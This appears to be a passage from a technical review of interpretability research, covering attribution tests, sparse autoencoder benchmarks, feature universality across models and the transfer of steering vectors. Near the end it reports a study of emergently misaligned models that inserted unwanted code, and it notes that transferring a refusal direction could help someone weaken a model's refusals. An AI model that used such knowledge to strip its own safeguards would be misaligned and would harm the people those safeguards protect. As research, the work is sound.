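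This reply works against the general claim, but a developer could make the narrower claim that the method is meant only for trained networks. The hand-built example would then count only if the cause of the failure also exists in trained networks. It probably does for the black baseline, since trained networks also respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs. The evidence is weaker for DeepSHAP's mixed signs, because the researchers saw similar maps for a trained VGG-16 but had no ground truth for that network to show that the signs were wrong.

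A compromise is to plant a known shortcut in the training data of an ordinary network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how Bastings and colleagues insert certain words into texts, verify that the trained model relies on them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. This keeps the network realistic but provides ground truth only for the planted words.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose testing explanations without known answers. They object that many tests compare explanations with an answer that stays the same when the model changes. This objection does not apply to AttributionLab, where the answer follows from the network's own weights. The paper's method, AXE, takes the few input features that an explanation ranks highest, finds real cases with similar values for those features, and checks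 whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained.

To test AXE, Rawal and colleagues used models that discriminated by sex or race, which an attacker had altered so that common attribution methods would highlight an innocuous feature instead. AXE scored the correct explanations above the false ones in all ten comparisons. Two scores based on perturbing the inputs failed in three and seven comparisons, respectively. The experiments used only tabular data, and the researchers could tell which explanations were correct only because they knew what the models used. AXE also measures whether an input feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If a scanner's mark and a shadow on the lung always appeared together, AXE would rate them equally even if the network used only the mark.

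There may also be no single correct score. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures whether the selected input features alone preserve the output, and comprehensiveness measures whether removing them lowers it. In the Persian cat example, an explanation that names only the ears scores perfectly on sufficiency but fails completely on comprehensiveness.

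Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" does not settle how a reader should interpret it, and that the interpretation must depend on what the explanation is used for. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Khakzar reached a similar view in the thesis, that each test is informative from its own perspective, but did not explain how to choose among them. AttributionLab largely avoids the problem because every coloured pixel adds the same amount to its colour's total. For the same reason, it can show little about how methods treat redundant input features, which the 2022 saturation test examines.

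### Interventions on learned features

No one can set the weights of a large language model by hand, so researchers who study learned features mostly use causal interventions in place of ground truth. For example, they can strengthen a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" and check whether this makes the model talk about the bridge. If it does, the result supports the label. Davies and Khakzar describe three limits to this kind of evidence.

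An intervention may be incomplete. Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a language model's early layers by removing everything a linear probe could read there, but probes could often still recover the properties in later layers. If the output stays the same after such an erasure, the model may still be using the property in a form that the erasure did not remove.

A more powerful intervention may fully erase the property but also damage other learned features, and that damage might cause any change in the output. Researchers also have to choose a baseline when they switch off a component, and can set its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Davies and Khakzar prefer the average where it is available, because later components may depend on the usual level of activity.

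Even a clean intervention cannot rule out rival explanations, because the Rashomon effect applies to causal experiments too. Davies and Khakzar cite cases in which disabling random circuits had a similar effect to disabling circuits that researchers carefully matched to the behaviour. An experiment without such a random comparison can therefore make a circuit seem more important to the behaviour than it is.

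Korznikov and colleagues made this kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders. They tested whether learned features allow targeted changes to a model's behaviour. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72, so success in steering a model is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

Researchers have therefore built known-answer tests for autoencoders as well. Korznikov and colleagues included an easier version of the artificial activations described above, in which all 3,200 directions were active equally often. TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each one. It recovered only three directions but accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations, which would have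 looked respectable if the correct directions had not been known.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made the artificial activations more realistic. Their standard model has 16,384 known features in a space of 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. No autoencoder design was perfect. Matryoshka autoencoders were the best at recovering the known features but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the activations well by exploiting interference between overlapping directions, without learning the true features.

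The reasoning is the same as in AttributionLab. Autoencoders are designed on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions, and here that assumption is true by construction, so a design that fails is unlikely to work on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that several patterns known from real language models reappeared in their artificial data, which partly answers the objection that the test is unrealistic. The benchmark can show whether an autoencoder recovers what is encoded in the activations. Unlike AttributionLab, it can't test whether a method finds what a network uses, because no network uses these activations to produce an output.

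*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial model to check the scores that researchers normally judge autoencoders by. It compares each score with the autoencoder's true quality, much as Zhang and colleagues checked the insertion test. This comparison can validate only some of the usual scores, including one based on probes.

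## Would features shared between models let findings carry over?

Davies and Khakzar pointed out in August 2024 that researchers have to interpret learned features afresh for each new model or layer, or even when they train another autoencoder. Probes need less work because researchers can label example texts once and reuse them on any model. With one 16,384-feature autoencoder for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, researchers need about 426,000 descriptions, and they can't assume that any of these hold for the larger Gemma-2-9B. Without a common set of features, they also can't directly compare two models.

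Findings from one model might carry over to others if the universality hypothesis is true. In its strong form, models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. In its weak form, they learn similar things but may implement them differently. Lan and colleagues, whom Khakzar advised, tested a version of the weak form in a study first released in October 2024 and revised in 2025. They proposed that two models' features may be arranged similarly relative to each other even if the individual features differ. In the same way, two maps of a city can have different labels and orientations but show the same arrangement of landmarks.

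### Comparing two sets of features

Lan and colleagues first had to work out which features correspond, since features in an autoencoder are numbered arbitrarily. They ran the same text through both models and recorded how active each feature was at every token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit). They matched each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. This works only if both models split text into the same tokens.

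The researchers discarded most of the matches, typically keeping about 20 per cent of the pairs. They removed features that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or line breaks, because these made poor pairs. For example, an exclamation mark after a name and one after a word for food may activate features that have nothing else in common. They also required the two features in a pair to share at least one of their five top tokens, and removed matches where several features had the same partner.

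The autoencoder's decoder gives each surviving feature a direction in its own model. Listing these directions in matching order produces one table per model, with a row for each pair of matched features. The columns cannot be compared one by one, because each model uses its own axes and Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 columns while Gemma-2-9B has 3,584. Lan and colleagues therefore used two measures that do not depend on the axes.

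Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each table to the dimensions along which the features vary most. It then finds pairs of weighted sums of these dimensions, one from each table, that correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the best correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two features within each model and checks whether these distances have the same rank order in both models.

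The two measures can give different results. Suppose one model places "dog" at (0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0) and "car" at (0, 3), and another stretches the horizontal axis fourfold, which moves "cat" to (4, 0). A linear formula still converts one arrangement exactly into the other, so the canonical correlations are perfect. But in the second model "dog" is closer to "car" than to "cat", and the RSA score falls to 0.5.

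Lan and colleagues compared every score with scores from shuffled pairs. The matching depends only on when features are active, and the scores depend only on the features' directions, so good matches do not guarantee high scores.

### How similar are the spaces?

The middle layers of the models matched best. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs. Their RSA score was only 0.195, though shuffled pairs scored almost zero. The researchers could compare Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B only at a late layer, where the SVCCA score was 0.3 after they filtered out all but 7 per cent of the pairs.

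Even closely related models do not score much higher than 0.195 on RSA. When Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-1-2B with its instruction-tuned version, they got 0.84 for SVCCA and 0.25 for RSA.

They also compared groups of features that respond to related words. The table gives SVCCA scores comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

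| Group | Pythia: pairs | Score | Shuffled | Gemma: pairs | Score | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

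The shuffled scores rise as the groups shrink because a strong correlation is more likely to occur by chance among a few features than among many. Ignoring sign, the correlation between two unrelated lists of *n* numbers averages about 0.8/√*n*. That gives 0.05 for 228 features and 0.16 for 24, close to the shuffled scores in the table. A small group therefore needs a higher score to be convincing. Gemma's 21 country features scored 0.39, but shuffled pairs scored at least as high about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.07), so this match may be a coincidence.

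The close fit to 0.8/√*n* also suggests that the SVCCA scores reflect only one or two dimensions of each space, since fitting many dimensions to so few features would have produced much higher shuffled scores. If so, the spaces could agree in their most prominent dimension but differ in most others, which would help explain the low RSA scores.

The group names fit their features somewhat loosely. Lan and colleagues edited keyword lists suggested by GPT-4 and used them to build the groups. Of the 24 "emotion" features, four in one Pythia model and five in the other responded to the word "free".

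Another worry is that the similarity comes from the text rather than from what the models learned, because autoencoders find nameable features even in networks with random weights. Lan and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m with others trained on a copy that had random weights everywhere except in the layer that turns tokens into numbers. The scores were very low, and only about 1 per cent of the pairs remained after filtering. This supports the view that the similarity depends on training, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained these autoencoders on 100 million tokens, against 8.2 billion for the public ones, and with autoencoders of this quality only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs remained even between ordinary models.

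The results therefore support only the claim that some groups of matched features have related arrangements in related models. All the models in each comparison came from the same family. The filtering also selected the features most likely to agree, so the high scores are little evidence about the 80 per cent of pairs that it removed. Lan and colleagues accept that many features have no counterpart, and they do not claim to have found "true features", the basic units that a model's activations might consist of.

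The paper also infers that steering vectors and similar techniques may transfer between models through a suitable transformation, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices test this by moving a steering vector from one model to another. It expresses the hope that universal features will help researchers find and control harmful representations, and so make AI systems safer. This would require findings that are reliable in the first model and that transfer to others.

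### Different dictionaries for the same model

Some of the mismatch between models may come from the autoencoders. Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model, Pythia-70m, changing only the random starting point. Their average SVCCA score at matching layers was 0.376, while the same experiment on a tiny one-layer model gave 0.94. A low score between two models could therefore mean that the models represent different concepts or that the autoencoders divided up the same concepts differently.

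*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares the features that autoencoders learn in different training runs. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Even these tended to lie in the same small regions of the activation space from run to run, but each autoencoder learned different directions within a region. This supports Lan and colleagues' decision to compare spaces instead of single features, at least within one model.

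The labelling problem is also harder if two autoencoders describe the same region with different directions, because a direction correctly named in one may have no exact equivalent in the other. Hindupur and colleagues, whom Lan and colleagues cite, argue that no single autoencoder design suits every kind of concept, so standardising the design would not necessarily help.

### One dictionary for several models

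Researchers can train a single dictionary for several models instead of matching separate dictionaries after training. Thasarathan and colleagues did this for vision models in 2025 with "universal" autoencoders, which use one model's activations to select features and rebuild every model's activations from those features.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a shared dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers cut the text into stretches that end at the same point for every model. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number, such as 500, is meant to stand for the same concept in all four. The researchers trained the autoencoder to rebuild one model's activations from another's features.

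The shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variation in the activations on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate autoencoders. The universal design from vision research explained 76.0 per cent on the same data. When each model selected features on its own, the activity of the shared features correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as the activity of features that were trained separately and matched afterwards. Ognev and colleagues could also add a new model by training only its encoder and decoder, keeping the existing dictionary and descriptions.

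This comes closest to solving the problem that Davies and Khakzar described. One description per shared feature worked about as well as descriptions written for separate autoencoders, but the researchers compared only descriptions that passed a high threshold for clarity. The training also pushes the features to agree, so the result is not evidence that the models arrived at the same features independently. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tried.

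*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a model added later. The researchers translated four models' activations into a common space and trained one autoencoder there, with 32 features active at a time. Given the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as large for an OLMo model whose activations the autoencoder had not been trained on.

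Venhoff and colleagues reused a dictionary of Gemma's text features on images instead of on another language model. The features' descriptions began to match the images around layer 18. For each of 1,000 examples, they took the three features that the image activated most strongly, excluding any that were active for more than 5 per cent of images, and counted a match if at least one description strongly fitted something in the picture. For comparison, they ran the same check on written versions of the information.

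The experiment saved the work of naming a new set of features. It also relied on a smaller transfer, from the base Gemma-2-2B, on which the autoencoders were trained, to its instruction-tuned version. But the experiment is weak evidence that image and language networks learn the same features independently, because Venhoff and colleagues trained the connecting layer so that Gemma would answer questions about images, and the match appeared only after Gemma had processed the image through many of its own layers. They also did not change any of the matched features to see whether Gemma's answers depended on them.

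### Moving a direction into another model

Later experiments have tested the transfer that Lan and colleagues only inferred. Researchers usually run the same text through two models and fit a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They can then pass a steering vector from the first model through the map and add the result to the second model's activations.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred features between models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma families. When they moved steering vectors that made one Gemma model answer in another language to a Gemma model of a different size, the vectors for some languages worked nearly as well as the second model's own, while others hardly worked at all. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

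They also transferred whole autoencoders. These performed worse in the larger model than autoencoders trained on it, but were good starting points for further training. Between two Pythia models, starting from a transferred autoencoder cut the computation needed to reach high accuracy by 30 to 50 per cent. Features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for particular subjects tended to transfer either well or badly. Many features that interest safety researchers are probably of this less predictable kind.

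A change in behaviour does not by itself show that a particular finding has transferred. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four small models from different families on insecure code, and they then often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a direction found in the same model reduced the number of such answers by between 21 and 51, out of 115. Directions mapped from other models reduced it by between 13 and 46 in six of the twelve pairings, but random directions, or directions at right angles to the mapped one, often did about as well. When the direction came from the same model, the controls did not do as well as the real direction in three of the four models.

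Syed concludes that the effect was real but did not depend on the specific direction. One possible reason is that mapping made the directions very long. The controls had the same length as the mapped directions, and almost any push that large might have disrupted the unwanted code.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used similar controls in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* and got a more favourable result. They tested all 110 source-target pairs of 11 models, which came from five families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For one of their tools, they used 50 labelled questions to compute a direction in the source model that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They transferred this direction to the target model and measured the resulting improvement as a fraction of the improvement from the target's own direction.

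The result depended on the text used to fit the map. With ordinary questions, the transferred direction achieved 77 per cent of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 16 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Adding unlabelled questions with candidate answers raised these figures to 98 and 88 per cent. Random directions gave no improvement on either test. The original text had included 600 ARC questions, but without answers, so it provided little information for mapping the activations that the direction was meant to evaluate.

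The mathematics explains why. The researchers fitted the map with ridge regression, which holds down the map's weights with a penalty λ. If the two models correspond linearly, the map multiplies the part of a direction that lies along each main axis of the training data by

*s* / (*s* + λ)

where *s* measures how much the training text varies along that axis. When *s* is 19 times λ, 95 per cent of that part survives. When *s* is zero, the map removes it completely, even if the two models represent the concept in exactly the same way.

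Armstrong and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer too much from a similarity score. Their models had similar representations overall, scoring 0.84 out of 1 on a common measure, yet a map fitted only on mathematics problems achieved 15 per cent of the improvement on TruthfulQA and made answers on ARC worse. The experiment supports Lan and colleagues' inference about steering vectors and extends it to unrelated model families. However, Armstrong and colleagues did not test autoencoder features or circuits, or whether a high SVCCA score between autoencoders predicts successful transfer.

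Each autoencoder feature has two directions. The encoder's direction detects the feature, as a probe does, and the decoder's direction writes it into the activations, as a steering vector does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that moving these directions from one model to another requires different rules. Suppose the second model represents a concept with numbers twice as large. A steering vector then has to double to have the same effect, but a probe's weight has to halve to give the same score. Lan and colleagues compared only decoder directions, so their scores do not show whether features in two models also detect concepts in a similar way.

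Steering may transfer more easily than interpretation. *VERS* (2026) mapped a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters into larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion. Steering with it shortened the models' reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size. The researchers also tried to reuse a tool that describes the small model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The rebuilt activations kept 63 per cent of the original variation on the small model but only 33 to 39 per cent on two larger ones, where the descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger model.

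Some evidence supports the hope about safety. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, report that interventions against harmful use of software tools transferred from smaller models to larger ones in the same family, up to 70 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues transferred a direction that makes models refuse requests, and their random controls had almost no effect. They acknowledge that the same correspondence can also help someone with access to a model's internal activations weaken its refusals.

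How much labelling a transfer saves depends on the finding. Armstrong and colleagues could find the refusal direction in the target model from the same prompts they used to transfer it, so the transfer saved no labelling. The transferred direction for correct answers on ARC worked about as well as one built in the target model from about 25 labelled questions, but one built there from 200 worked better.
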